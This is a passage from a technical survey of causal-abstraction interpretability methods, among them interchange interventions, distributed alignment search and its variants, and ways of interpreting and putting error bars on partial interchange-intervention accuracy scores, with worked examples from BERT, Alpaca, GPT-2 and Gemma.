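The sources in *MIB* differ from the base in the position of the answer, in the letters, or in both. When only the letters differ, swapping the position should change nothing, so a swap with no effect passes those tests. If the three kinds of source count equally, that is a third of all the tests, and swapping random directions scored 33% in Muratore and Mathis's runs. Copying a token's whole activation vector averaged 44% across Gemma's layers, and a method that learns which directions to copy averaged 77%.

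Another way to separate rival hypotheses is to use different answer words in the two prompts. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) uses the labels "true" and "false" in the source prompt, and "cat" and "dog" for the same two classes in the base prompt. It pairs prompts so that a successful swap must change the output, for example from "dog" to "cat". If the swap had copied the source's answer word instead of the underlying judgement, the output would have been "true" or "false".

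Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, compared four complete algorithms. They gave Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, a price range and an amount, and told it to say yes only if the amount was within the range. Each algorithm solves the task perfectly, but they have different intermediate variables:

- Whether the amount is above the lower limit.
- Two variables, for whether it is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one.
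- The midpoint of the range, from which the algorithm measures the distance to the amount.
- The range itself, stored as a single unit.

Wu and colleagues learned an alignment for each algorithm. The two algorithms that check the limits reached an IIA of 0.85 or higher, while the other two peaked at around 0.72. For a baseline, the researchers replaced the learned directions with random ones. This gave an IIA of about 0.50 for the algorithms that check the limits and about 0.60 for the others, whose swaps change the correct answer less often. The successful hypotheses therefore beat their baseline by at least about 0.35, and the unsuccessful ones by only about 0.12.

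Alpaca answered only 85% of the questions correctly, and a network's ordinary errors usually carry over into the swaps, which put a ceiling on the algorithms' scores. Both successful algorithms reached this ceiling. They are compatible, because removing the upper-limit variable from the second gives the first.

Discarding wrong answers mostly removes this ceiling, but it also limits the explanation to cases where the network succeeds. Mueller and colleagues drop every example that a model gets wrong on either the base or the source, and suggest explaining failures as a possible extension. This restriction matters for safety research, where people often most want to understand the failures.

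### Activation patching and causal mediation

Many researchers call this swap "activation patching". Geiger and colleagues propose using the term only for the swap, but others use it more broadly. For them, it can also include setting activations to zero, adding noise to them, or pushing them to values that no input produces.

Patching studies often ask how much a component matters, without predicting a particular new output. This is the question of causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of changing an input into a part that passes through some chosen component and a part that bypasses it. Suppose we change the input of the thirteen-neuron network from (1, 1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 0, 1). Mediation analysis then distinguishes three effects:

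- The total effect is the change in the output. Y goes from 0.01 to 0, so the total effect is −0.01.
- The indirect effect is the part that passes through G1 and G2. To find it, run the new input with G1 and G2 restored to their old values. Y returns to 0.01, so the indirect effect is also −0.01.
- The direct effect is the part that bypasses them. Run the old input with G1 and G2 at their new values. Y is already 0, so nothing remains for other routes and the direct effect is 0.

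G1 and G2 therefore carry the whole effect, but so does the second hidden layer, since everything that reaches the output passes through it. Mediation cannot show that G1 and G2 encode B1 while the second hidden layer encodes something else. The earlier pair of inputs, (1, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 0), can show this difference, because copying G1 and G2 changes the answer to "same", as the hypothesis about B1 predicts, while copying the second hidden layer leaves it at "different".

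Geiger and colleagues classify mediation analysis as a special case of causal abstraction in which the algorithm is a chain from input to mediator to output. The result of an experiment can depend on whether a swap has the predicted effect or just some effect. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) studied whether a model that handles images and text uses the spatial facts it can report. In 384 swaps on 16 pairs of problems, thirteen answers changed, but none changed to the predicted output, so the swaps gave no evidence for the hypothesis.

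### An early case: natural language inference

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* also applied the method to natural language inference, a harder task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences came from templates that combine words like "every", "no" and "not" with adjectives and adverbs. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread".

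The dataset's labels came from a known algorithm that works up a tree, first comparing matching words in the two sentences, then matching phrases, and finally the whole sentences. The researchers tested each intermediate comparison separately. For each one, they wrote a smaller algorithm that makes only that comparison and then computes the answer from the result and the remaining words. One of these algorithms first works out the relation between the two object noun phrases, such as "bread" and "fresh bread".

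They trained two networks. BERT, a pretrained language model, reached 88.5% accuracy on new examples, while an older kind of recurrent network reached 46.3%. For each comparison, they searched only the activation vectors above the relevant words and, in BERT, above the special markers that frame the sentences. They searched 11 of BERT's 12 layers.

At each location, they took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and tried all 1,000,000 ordered pairs. They called a pair "impactful" if the algorithm predicted that the swap would change the answer. For example, if the swap changes the relation between two noun phrases from "the first is broader" to "the first is narrower", the label of the whole sentence pair can change from entailment to neutral.

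They summarised the results with a stricter measure than an average. They linked two examples if the swap succeeded in both directions, then looked for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other. On such a group, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network at that location. For almost every comparison in the tree, BERT's largest group contained a substantial share of the 1,000 examples, whereas the recurrent network's groups were much smaller.

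For the object noun phrases, the best location was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence's object. On the examples in the group, BERT had by then combined the nouns and adjectives of both objects into a representation of how the two phrases relate, and it used this representation to reach its answer. Probes could decode the relation at nearly every location, but swapping the activations showed that in most of these places BERT did not use it.

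Two features of the study weaken its result. First, a group counted if it had just one impactful link, so most of its pairs could be ones where the answer should stay the same, though the researchers also reported success rates on impactful pairs separately. Second, both networks had also trained on pairs of phrases labelled with the same relations the researchers later looked for. Without these extra examples, BERT's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.5%. The study therefore shows that swaps can locate an intermediate step in a language model, but not that BERT would have developed this step from sentence labels alone.

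The search was also slow, with 154 sets of swaps, one for each comparison and layer, that took an average of 1.15 hours each. It considered only whole activation vectors at a few chosen words, so it could easily have missed a variable that shared a vector with other variables and occupied only a few of its directions.

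## Finding where a network encodes a variable

Researchers need a candidate alignment before they can test it with an interchange intervention. Before 2023, they searched for alignments by brute force, running the swaps on one group of neurons after another and recording the IIA for each.

Testing every possible group of neurons is infeasible. A layer of 16 neurons contains 12,870 groups of eight, and the number of groups of 64 in one of BERT's 768-neuron layers has 95 digits. Researchers therefore tried only a few candidates, such as runs of neighbouring neurons, even though the order of neurons in a layer is usually arbitrary. Even a complete search would fail when two variables share neurons, because no group separates them.

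### A variable spread over two neurons

Suppose a layer of two neurons stores the variables B1 and B2 of hierarchical equality, with 1 for True and 0 for False, as a sum and a difference:

h = (B1 + B2, B1 − B2)/√2

The base input has B1 = 0 and B2 = 1, so its activations are (0.71, −0.71). The source input has B1 = 1 and B2 = 0, which gives (0.71, 0.71). The correct answer to both is "different". If we could copy B1 alone from the source, both variables would be 1 and the answer should become "same". There are several swaps to try:

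- Swapping neuron 1 changes nothing, because its activation is 0.71 on both inputs. The answer stays "different".
- Swapping neuron 2 gives (0.71, 0.71), which is the source's whole vector. Both variables change, and the answer is still "different". Swapping both neurons does the same.
- Swapping the position along the direction (1, 1)/√2 gives (√2, 0), which decodes to B1 = 1 and B2 = 1. Only B1 has changed, and the answer becomes "same".

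To get the last result, we subtract the base vector from the source vector, which leaves (0, √2). The part of this difference that lies along (1, 1)/√2 has length 1, so we add (0.71, 0.71) to the base vector and get (1.41, 0).

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by gradient descent, the procedure that also trains neural networks, in which a computer adjusts numbers in small steps that reduce an error. Geiger, Wu and three colleagues introduced it in 2023 in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The swap has a short formula:

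h' = h_base + WWᵀ(h_source − h_base)

Here h_base and h_source are the layer's n activations on the two inputs, and W is an n × k matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives the difference between the two sets of activations along each of the k directions, and multiplying by W converts those k differences into changes to the n activations. The part of h_base perpendicular to the k directions stays the same.

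The original version learned a full n × n orthogonal matrix, used it to rotate the whole layer, overwrote the first k coordinates, and rotated back. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) learned only the k columns needed, which gives the same result with less computation. Mueller and colleagues do the same.

Training goes as follows:

1. Choose a layer and a value of k, and start with random directions.
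2. Draw a base and a source input and carry out the interchange intervention, with h' as the swapped activations.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the answer the algorithm gives after the matching change. If p is 0.2 the loss is 1.61, and if p is 0.9 it is 0.11.
4. Adjust W slightly to reduce the loss, and repeat with new pairs.

Training changes only W, not the network's weights or the algorithm. If the algorithm has two variables, each gets its own set of columns in W, perpendicular to the other's. Training then mixes swaps of one variable with swaps of both, each from a different source.

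In the two-neuron layer, W is a single direction, and training rotates it. At 0° from the first axis, W coincides with neuron 1, and at 90° it coincides with neuron 2. At 30°, the swap above gives B1 = 0.68 and B2 = 1.18, already close to the intended values of 1 and 1, and at 45° it gives exactly those values. Because the swap's effect changes smoothly with the angle, training can use the loss to determine which way to rotate W. A search over groups of neurons can't use the loss this way because there are no intermediate positions between groups.

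### The first results, on hierarchical equality

The 2023 experiments used a network with three hidden layers that solved hierarchical equality perfectly, including for objects that were not in its training data. The researchers ran DAS on 640,000 examples, which took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. They compared it with a brute-force search over windows of neighbouring neurons. They also took each learned rotation and replaced it with the nearest alignment that used whole neurons. These are the IIA scores for the network with 16 neurons per layer, where DAS gave each variable eight directions:

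| Variables tested | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 and B2 | DAS | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| B1 and B2 | Window search | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| B1 and B2 | Nearest whole neurons | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| B1 alone | DAS | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | DAS | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The first layer encodes both equalities, but none of the whole-neuron alignments that the researchers tried came close to showing this. The two variables are mostly gone by the second layer, as expected if the network had begun to combine them into an answer. In the first layer, DAS still reached 0.88 with only one direction per variable, and 0.97 with two.

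The score of 0.90 for B1 alone looks odd, because an alignment that is perfect for both variables already contains a good one for B1. Gradient descent had probably found a poor solution. A middling DAS score can therefore mean that the search failed, even when the network encodes the variable. The table also somewhat overstates DAS's performance, since it reports the best of three runs, measured on training data.

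The directions for B1 might encode an equality, or they might encode the two objects and leave a later layer to compare them. To test this, a second round of DAS searched inside the subspace for B1 for the identity of the first object. It scored 0.51, which is chance, so the network had computed the relation and discarded the objects' identities.

The same check gave the opposite result for BERT. The researchers had trained it to judge pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". In the ninth layer, DAS found 256 directions that seemed to encode whether one word entails the other, with an IIA of 1.00. But those directions split almost perfectly, at 0.98, into parts that encode the individual words, so they recorded the words themselves rather than the relation between them. I put more weight on this finding than on the comparison with brute force, because the paper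 prints the same nine brute-force scores for both tasks, probably through a copying error in one of them.

Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) returned to hierarchical equality in *PLOT*, using a similar network, and found that whole neurons can do nearly as well as rotations. Averaged over ten trained networks, DAS scored 0.997 and their selected neurons scored 0.993. Their method is more flexible than the 2023 baselines because it chooses neurons from all three layers at once and can change each one's value by more or less than a full swap would. So a poor score for windows of neurons doesn't prove that a rotation is necessary.

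### Boundless DAS and the Alpaca price task

DAS requires the researcher to choose k, the size of the subspace. Trying every size for a layer with 1,024 dimensions would take 1,024 runs. Boundless DAS, which Wu and colleagues introduced later in 2023, learns the size along with the rotation. After rotating the layer, it gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source's value to copy in. The weights fall gradually from close to 1 inside a boundary to close to 0 outside it, so gradient descent can move the boundary. The drop becomes steeper during training, and at the end the method rounds each weight to 0 or 1.

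They used it to learn the alignments for their four algorithms in the Alpaca price task. They searched seven layers, at every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. The table gives the highest IIA at any of these places, together with the results of several further tests:

| Algorithm | Test | Alpaca's accuracy | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | Main experiment | 0.85 | 0.90 |
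| Both limits | Main experiment | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Midpoint | Main experiment | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Whole range | Main experiment | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Lower limit | A price range not used in training | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both limits | Irrelevant text before the instruction | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Both limits | "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Both limits | Only questions that Alpaca gets wrong | 0 | 0.71 |

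The tests on changed prompts are the best part of the study. Wu and colleagues trained the alignment on "between 5.49 and 8.49 dollars" and tested it on "between 2.51 and 5.51 dollars" without further training. The IIA should have fallen if the directions encoded particular prices, but it didn't. The test with "True" and "False" similarly makes it unlikely that the directions just encode the word "yes", except in the last few layers at the final token, where the scores dropped.

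The variables were strongest around layer 10 at one token late in the prompt, faded over the next four tokens, and reappeared at the final token, where the model gives its answer. Each needed only 5 to 10% of the 4,096 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues compare the score of 0.71 on wrong answers with an accuracy of zero and suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism when it fails. This comparison makes the score look more impressive than it is, because there are only two possible answers. If Alpaca wrongly says "yes" and the swap should change the correct answer from "no" to "yes", a swap that does nothing counts as a success. If the swaps change the correct answer about half the time, as they seem to in the main experiment, swaps that do nothing would score about 0.5.

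They also ran Boundless DAS on a model of the same size with random weights, which can't do the task. It reached an IIA of up to 69%, roughly what one gets by always giving the more common answer. This alignment scored 0% on all the changed prompts and on a second random model. A network with billions of parameters evidently contains enough accidental structure for DAS to reach a high score, which disappears only when someone tests the alignment on new inputs.

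### Learned masks

Differential binary masking, which Huang and colleagues describe, is a simpler alternative to a rotation. It gives each neuron a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its source activation to copy in. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's answers, a penalty keeps most weights near zero, and the researcher rounds them at the end. This replaces the search over groups of neurons with a single training run. It still cannot succeed in the two-neuron example, because after rounding it can only swap neuron 1, neuron 2, both or neither.

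Masks are more useful when they select something other than neurons. *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023) learned masks over a model's components. It combined several interventions with known intended effects into one loss, and found that rounding the mask weights made little difference. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) used a mask to select directions from a standard decomposition of the activations, and 80 training examples were enough. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) used one to select a few attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) selected from units that describe local regions of activation space.

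Chang and colleagues compared several of these options on the multiple-choice task in the language model Gemma-2 2B. Averaged over the answer's position and its letter, masks over neurons reached an IIA of 72%. Masks over principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, reached 86%, and DAS reached 90%. Masks over principal components therefore achieved most of DAS's improvement over neuron masks without learning a rotation. The masks took about 15 minutes, while DAS, which had to search many layers and subspace sizes, took eight and a half hours.

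### Changing one attribute without the others

The ordinary DAS loss rewards a swap for changing the intended answer, but doesn't penalise it for changing other things unless the training pairs test them. Huang and colleagues studied this in the language model Llama2-7B, using facts about cities and other entities. For example, swapping the subspace for a city's continent should not change the model's answer about the city's language.

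Multi-task DAS adds a second term to the loss that averages the loss over all the other attributes, whose answers should stay the same. Huang and colleagues scored each method by averaging its success rates at changing the target attribute and at preserving the others. The extra term raised the score from 56.5% to 60.1% on entities held out of training and from 57.3% to 65.6% on held-out prompts. Copying the whole activation vector scored about 40%.

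A swap that changed a city's country also tended to change its language, and latitude and longitude tended to change together too. All five supervised methods in the study had trouble separating these pairs, so the entanglement probably comes from the model rather than the methods.

### Automating the search over locations

With DAS, the researcher must still choose which token to examine. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second neural network to choose it. This network receives a description such as "the country of a city" along with the model's activations on the base and source prompts. It then pairs a token in one prompt with a token in the other and adjusts a shared subspace to suit the attribute. On the same kinds of facts in Llama3-8B, the best version, with a separate network for each type of entity, scored 84.7% against 76.0% for multi-task DAS, but used about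 2.4 times as much compute.

A searcher this powerful can appear to succeed without finding the attribute. If it had access to the part of the base prompt that specifies the attribute in question, it could learn to swap only when the answer should change. Sun and colleagues therefore withheld that part of the prompt. They also made the searcher pair tokens one to one during testing, because blending many tokens would be closer to steering the model than to interpreting it.

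For city names of three tokens, the best version nearly always read the attribute from the last token of the source's name but wrote it into the second-to-last token of the base's. Sun and colleagues say that if a concept has a location, a method should read and write it in the same place. When they encouraged this, the score fell to 76.9%, barely above multi-task DAS. Most of the gain therefore came from letting the method read and write at different tokens, which makes the result harder to interpret as a location.

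PLOT, the method of Chang and colleagues, narrows the search with less computation. It swaps each candidate layer or group of neurons and records how the model's output changes, then does the same for each variable in the algorithm. It matches the two sets of changes using optimal transport, which pairs them to minimize the total mismatch. DAS then only has to run at the places that match. On the multiple-choice task, this took 25 minutes instead of eight and a half hours, and the IIA fell only from 90% to 88%.

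All these methods need someone to propose the algorithm first. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing method for learning cause and effect can recover a valid high-level model without a proposed algorithm, if a few underlying factors govern many low-level variables. Some entries in a 2025 competition loosened the alignment by replacing the rotation with a non-linear function, but the organisers caution in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) that such functions may be able to locate almost anything.

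### What the loss rewards

Important recent work on DAS concerns its loss. Swapping a learned direction often has a larger effect than swapping the whole layer, even though one would expect a part to have at most the effect of the whole. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts add up to the effect of swapping the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction.

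In the two-neuron layer, for example, if the learned direction is turned past 45° to 67.5°, the swap raises B1 to 1.21 and B2 falls from 1 to 0.5. Swapping the entire layer would raise B1 only to 1. A loss that always rewards a larger effect on B1 would favour the 67.5° direction, even though it isolates B1 less well.

Cross-entropy behaves like such a loss because it keeps falling as the intended answer becomes more probable. In one small language model given film reviews, swapping a single learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the size of the network's own effect, most of the excess disappeared, as it did at the same location across fourteen models. The problem may not show up in IIA, which measures only whether the answer changed, not by how much.

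Other researchers have changed the loss for similar reasons. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe a 2026 variant called CDAS, which trains the swap to reproduce the source run's probabilities for every possible next word. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) adds a second term that keeps the swapped activations close to ones the network produces by itself. Neither change rules out swaps that work through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

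### Choosing a layer, a token, a size and test data

When researchers run DAS on small models, they usually search every layer and token position. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) trained a separate alignment for every candidate layer and token, using one direction for each because the variables were binary. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also used one direction at every position and layer, and its summaries report the best layer at each position. The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high, so it is safer to choose the location on one set of examples and report the score on another.

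Huang and colleagues found that larger subspaces were better at changing the target attribute but worse at leaving the others alone, and that multi-task DAS did well with about 4% of the dimensions. A common shortcut is to choose the layer before the subspace size. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compared layers using four directions each, then compared sizes at the chosen layer.

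Held-out data should differ from the training data in whatever way the explanation is meant to generalize. Huang and colleagues held out a quarter of the entities in one test and a quarter of the prompt templates in another. They found that directions from Llama2-7B's early layers did not generalize to new entities, and that results for the country a city is in did not peak until layer 16 of 32.

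A careful search can also fail to find the variable. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carried digit in four-digit arithmetic in two versions of a model. The search used 1,024 pairs for training, 256 to choose among four layers, two positions and several runs, and 64 for the final test. Swapping the learned subspace produced the exact predicted answer for one of the 64 test pairs in the first version and eight in the second, even though each subspace took up about half of the layer. Scores on the 256 tuning pairs were just as low, so poor generalisation does not explain the result. The models may still encode the carry at another layer, across several tokens, or in a form that no rotation can separate.

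## Interpreting a partial score

An IIA near 1 supports an algorithm, and one no better than a useless swap gives it no support, but many experiments end somewhere in between. Suppose an alignment scores 0.78 on a task where a swap that does nothing would score about 0.5. Very different situations can produce this number:

- The activations encode the variable on every input, but imprecisely, so any swap has a 22% chance of failing.
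- The activations encode the variable on some inputs only. If swaps succeed when both inputs come from a favourable 88.3% of the input space and fail otherwise, the score is 0.883², or 0.78.
- The activations encode another variable, which often has the same effect on the answer as the intended one.

We can distinguish these cases by looking at which swaps fail, but not from the average. In the thirteen-neuron network, copying G1 without G2 to test B1 scored 69%, or 176 successes in 256 swaps. All 80 failures involve one input whose first pair is (0, 1) and one whose first pair is something else. Four inputs start with (0, 1), and all 16 swaps among them succeed, as do all 144 swaps among the other twelve. This happens because G1 encodes whether the first pair is (1, 0), which matches whether the pair's two values differ except when the pair is (0, 1).

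### Sorting inputs into buckets

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* tested BERT by searching for groups of examples on which every swap succeeds, a method that comes from *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020). From about seven million swaps at one location in BERT, the 2020 study found sets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. The set of 98 was far from a random sample, since it drew on only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the dataset (such as "pug" as opposed to "dog"). But the test is very strict, because a single failed swap keeps an example out of a set.

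*Bucketing the Good Apples* relaxes this requirement and adds a way to handle new inputs:

1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, and find a candidate alignment.
2. Swap every pair of inputs in both directions. Link two inputs if the network agrees with the algorithm both times.
3. Search for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible links exist. This is the target bucket. Finding the largest such group is too slow, so the search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and adds one input at a time, always choosing the one that keeps the group most densely linked.
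4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, using either a description of the input or features of the network's activations.

For the G1 alignment, the method would find a bucket of twelve inputs and another of four, with no links between them. The bucket of twelve is real evidence, because B1 is True for some of its inputs and False for others. In the bucket of four, B1 is always False, so no swap has to change anything, and a swap that had no effect would link these inputs just as well. A high score within a bucket therefore means little unless the variable's value differs among the inputs in that bucket.

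### A variable that tracks one branch of a formula

The first test of the method used GPT-2 small, an early language model, after further training on a logic task. The prompt ends with six tokens, t0 to t5, and the answer is True if (t2 ≠ t4 and t0 ≠ t5) or t1 = t3. If the three comparisons are labelled o1, o2 and o3, the formula is (o1 and o2) or o3. Each comparison is true half the time. The model answered 99.7% of test questions correctly.

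The researchers deliberately started with too simple a hypothesis, whose only variable was the final answer. Using DAS, they found that variable almost perfectly at the last token, as expected, but they also found a direction in layer 7, at an earlier token, that scored about 0.78. In nearly all inputs in the target bucket, "o1 and o2" was false, so the answer depended only on o3. This suggests that the direction encodes o3 and not the answer.

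Arithmetic supports this reading. If the swap copies only o3, the network's new answer is "(o1 and o2) or o3", with o1 and o2 taken from the base and o3 from the source. This matches the source's answer whenever the source's o3 is true, which is half the time. When the source's o3 is false, the answers match only if base and source agree on "o1 and o2", which happens in 10 of 16 cases. The expected score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.81, which is close to the observed 0.78, whereas a swap that did nothing would score 0.53.

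The researchers then added "o1 and o2" to the hypothesis as a separate variable and repeated the procedure. DAS found it almost perfectly at a later token, and less well at an earlier one in layer 5. Bucketing the weaker result gave a group in which o1 was always false. This group is weaker evidence because "o1 and o2" is also always false in it, so the swaps can't change its value. But a direct search found o1 at the same location. The researchers conclude that the model follows the formula as written, rather than the equivalent (o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3).

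### A hypothesis that fails in the middle of a list

A prompt might say that Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, then ask what Tim loves. To answer, a language model has to connect each person with the right item, which researchers call binding. Experiments with two or three such groups of person and item had suggested that models find the position of the relevant group (here the fourth) and then retrieve the item from that position. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this idea on lists of 20 groups in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

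They designed the source prompts to separate three hypotheses. For the base above, the source might pair Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and ask what Ann loves. The swap copies the activations at the last token, just before the model retrieves its answer. The predictions are as follows:

- If the activations encode a position, the model should answer "jam", from the second group in the base.
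- If they encode the name in the question, it should answer "ale", which is what Ann loves in the base.
- If they encode a pointer to the answer word, it should answer "pie".
- If they encode none of these, it should still answer "tea".

In Gemma-2 2B, position controlled the answer for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the predicted position, which suggests that position still influenced the answer, but imprecisely. In the middle of the list, the model relied more on the name when the answer was the last item in its group, and more on the pointer when it was the first.

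A pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from "pie" itself, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source's answer to "cod", a word that does not appear in the base. The model did not answer "cod" after a swap at the usual layer, but it did after a swap one layer later. The activations at the usual layer must therefore have indicated where to find the word without yet containing it.

They then built a causal model that adds up all three signals. The name and the pointer each raise the score of one group, while position raises the scores of a range of groups, and that range is wider in the middle of the list. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between this model's predicted probabilities and those of Gemma-2 2B averaged 0.95. A model using position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability, because it puts all its probability on one group, which is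 often the wrong one.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* found the failure in the middle without sorting the results by position. It tested the position hypothesis on 512 prompts with ten groups each, again in Gemma-2 2B, and only 24% of pairs were linked. The target bucket contained mostly prompts about the first three groups or the last one, while the remaining prompts were mostly about the fourth to ninth groups. A classifier that used only the group's position selected new prompts with an IIA of 90%, and one that used sparse autoencoder features reached 98%.

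This is the most convincing of the method's three cases. The target bucket covers four positions, so most swaps within it have to change the answer, and the result held up on new prompts. The comparison between the classifiers is harder to judge, because selecting fewer prompts can raise the IIA.

### A high score that a useless swap could match

The third case concerns facts about cities in Llama-3.1 8B. The researchers used multi-task DAS, which is designed to change one attribute without disturbing the others, to find a subspace for the language people speak in a city. They searched several layers and subspace sizes and chose layer 14. On held-out cities, the IIA was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were linked. Yet the method found one bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, with an IIA of about 98% within each.

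The researchers infer that the subspace separates a few large language groups instead of encoding language in general. The 98% for swaps between English-speaking cities is weak support even for this, because those swaps should leave the answer unchanged, and a swap that had no effect would score 100%. The buckets do show that the failures are concentrated in swaps between languages, the only ones that test whether the subspace carries a language from one city to another.

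The classifier predicted a city's bucket with 90% accuracy, but this is also inconclusive. A model's activations may well contain information about which language is spoken in a city even if swapping this particular subspace doesn't change the answer.

### Using different algorithms for different inputs

If an algorithm describes a network on only some inputs, another might describe it on the rest. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) studies this possibility in a version of GPT-2 small that adds three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, DAS could locate each number separately. By layer 11, it could locate only the total. Between those layers, the separate numbers and the sums of two numbers all had partial scores, which suggests that the network gets further in the calculation by a given layer on some inputs than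 on others.

A combined causal model assigns each input to one of several algorithms. For instance, it might add the first two numbers first when the first number is at most 3, and add the last two first when it is 4, 5 or 6. It gives any remaining inputs to a trivial algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the final total. This algorithm is always faithful, but it leaves the calculation unexplained. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure the strength of a combined model as the share of inputs that it does not leave to the trivial algorithm:

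strength = 1 − (inputs left to the trivial algorithm / all inputs)

There is a trade-off between strength, meaning how many inputs an explanation covers, and faithfulness, measured by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). One study explored this by setting a minimum IIA and giving each algorithm as many inputs as it could without going below that minimum. It chose the inputs greedily, starting with those whose swaps succeeded with the most other inputs. At layer 7 of the addition network, combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than single algorithms when the minimum was between 0.9 and 1. At 0.8, the difference disappeared.

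They repeated this with 64 logical expressions, such as "not (not X and Y)". When they required an IIA of 100%, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When they required only 80%, single algorithms covered all inputs.

These figures are less impressive when compared with a swap that does nothing. In the example, the variable that holds the value of "not X" differs between base and source half the time, and the difference affects the answer half the time, so a swap that does nothing would score 75%. It would also be perfect on the half of the inputs where the variable is true. A second true-or-false variable could cover half of the remaining inputs in the same way, bringing the total to 75%. The combination that reached 88% is harder to explain this way. So is the result for addition, where the variables take at least ten values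 and a swap that does nothing would agree with the algorithm at most about 10% of the time.

### Sampling error

A score of 0.78 is also an estimate from a limited number of swaps. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with the scores of language models on tests, and the same formula applies to swaps that either succeed or fail. If the n swaps are independent and a share p of them succeed, then

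standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 780 of 1,000 swaps succeed, the standard error of the success rate is √(0.78 × 0.22/1,000) = 0.013. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 2.6 percentage points, so it runs from 75.4% to 80.6%.

Swaps are independent if each one uses a newly drawn base and source. They usually aren't when researchers try every pair from a small set. With 32 inputs there are 992 ordered pairs, but one unusual input affects 62 of them. *Inference with Dyadic Data* (2015) analyses the same problem in data on trade between countries, where two pairs may be correlated because they share a country. It studies a variance estimate that allows for correlation between any two pairs that share a member.

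Suppose again that swaps succeed only when both inputs come from the favourable 88.3%. With 992 swaps among 32 inputs, the true margin is about 20 points, but the simple formula gives 2.6. With a million swaps among 1,000 inputs, the true margin is about 3.5 points, but the formula gives less than 0.1. Miller found a similar but milder effect in a reading test with many questions about each passage, where allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

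An interval of this kind also treats the alignment as fixed, although a different sample might have changed it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined this problem for circuit discovery, which searches for the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. They resampled the original dataset 100 times, reran the whole search on each new dataset, and found that the circuits varied a great deal. Repeating DAS on resampled inputs would similarly show how much an alignment varies.

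### Checking a score while the swaps are running

The ordinary interval assumes that researchers chose the number of swaps in advance. In practice, they often watch the score as it comes in and stop when it looks good, which makes them more likely to be misled by chance. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes "anytime-valid" intervals. With 95% probability, the true value stays inside the interval throughout the run, so researchers can stop whenever they like.

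The simplest version divides the 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points. After 1,000 swaps, its margin is 9.5 points. A comparable bound for a number of swaps fixed in advance has a margin of 4.3 points, which is wider than the usual 2.6 because it doesn't rely on an approximation. A better version works like a series of bets against each possible value of the true score. Bets against a wrong value tend to make money, and the method rules out a value once the winnings reach 20 times the initial stake. In Asiaee's experiments, this version needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps to confirm high scores. The reduction is greatest when nearly all swaps succeed, so it would be smaller for a score of 0.78.

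Asiaee's guarantees assume independent draws, so they don't apply directly to a table of all pairs of a few inputs. They also cover only one alignment chosen in advance. A researcher who tests 50 locations and reports the best one should divide the total allowed chance of error equally among them, which makes every interval wider.

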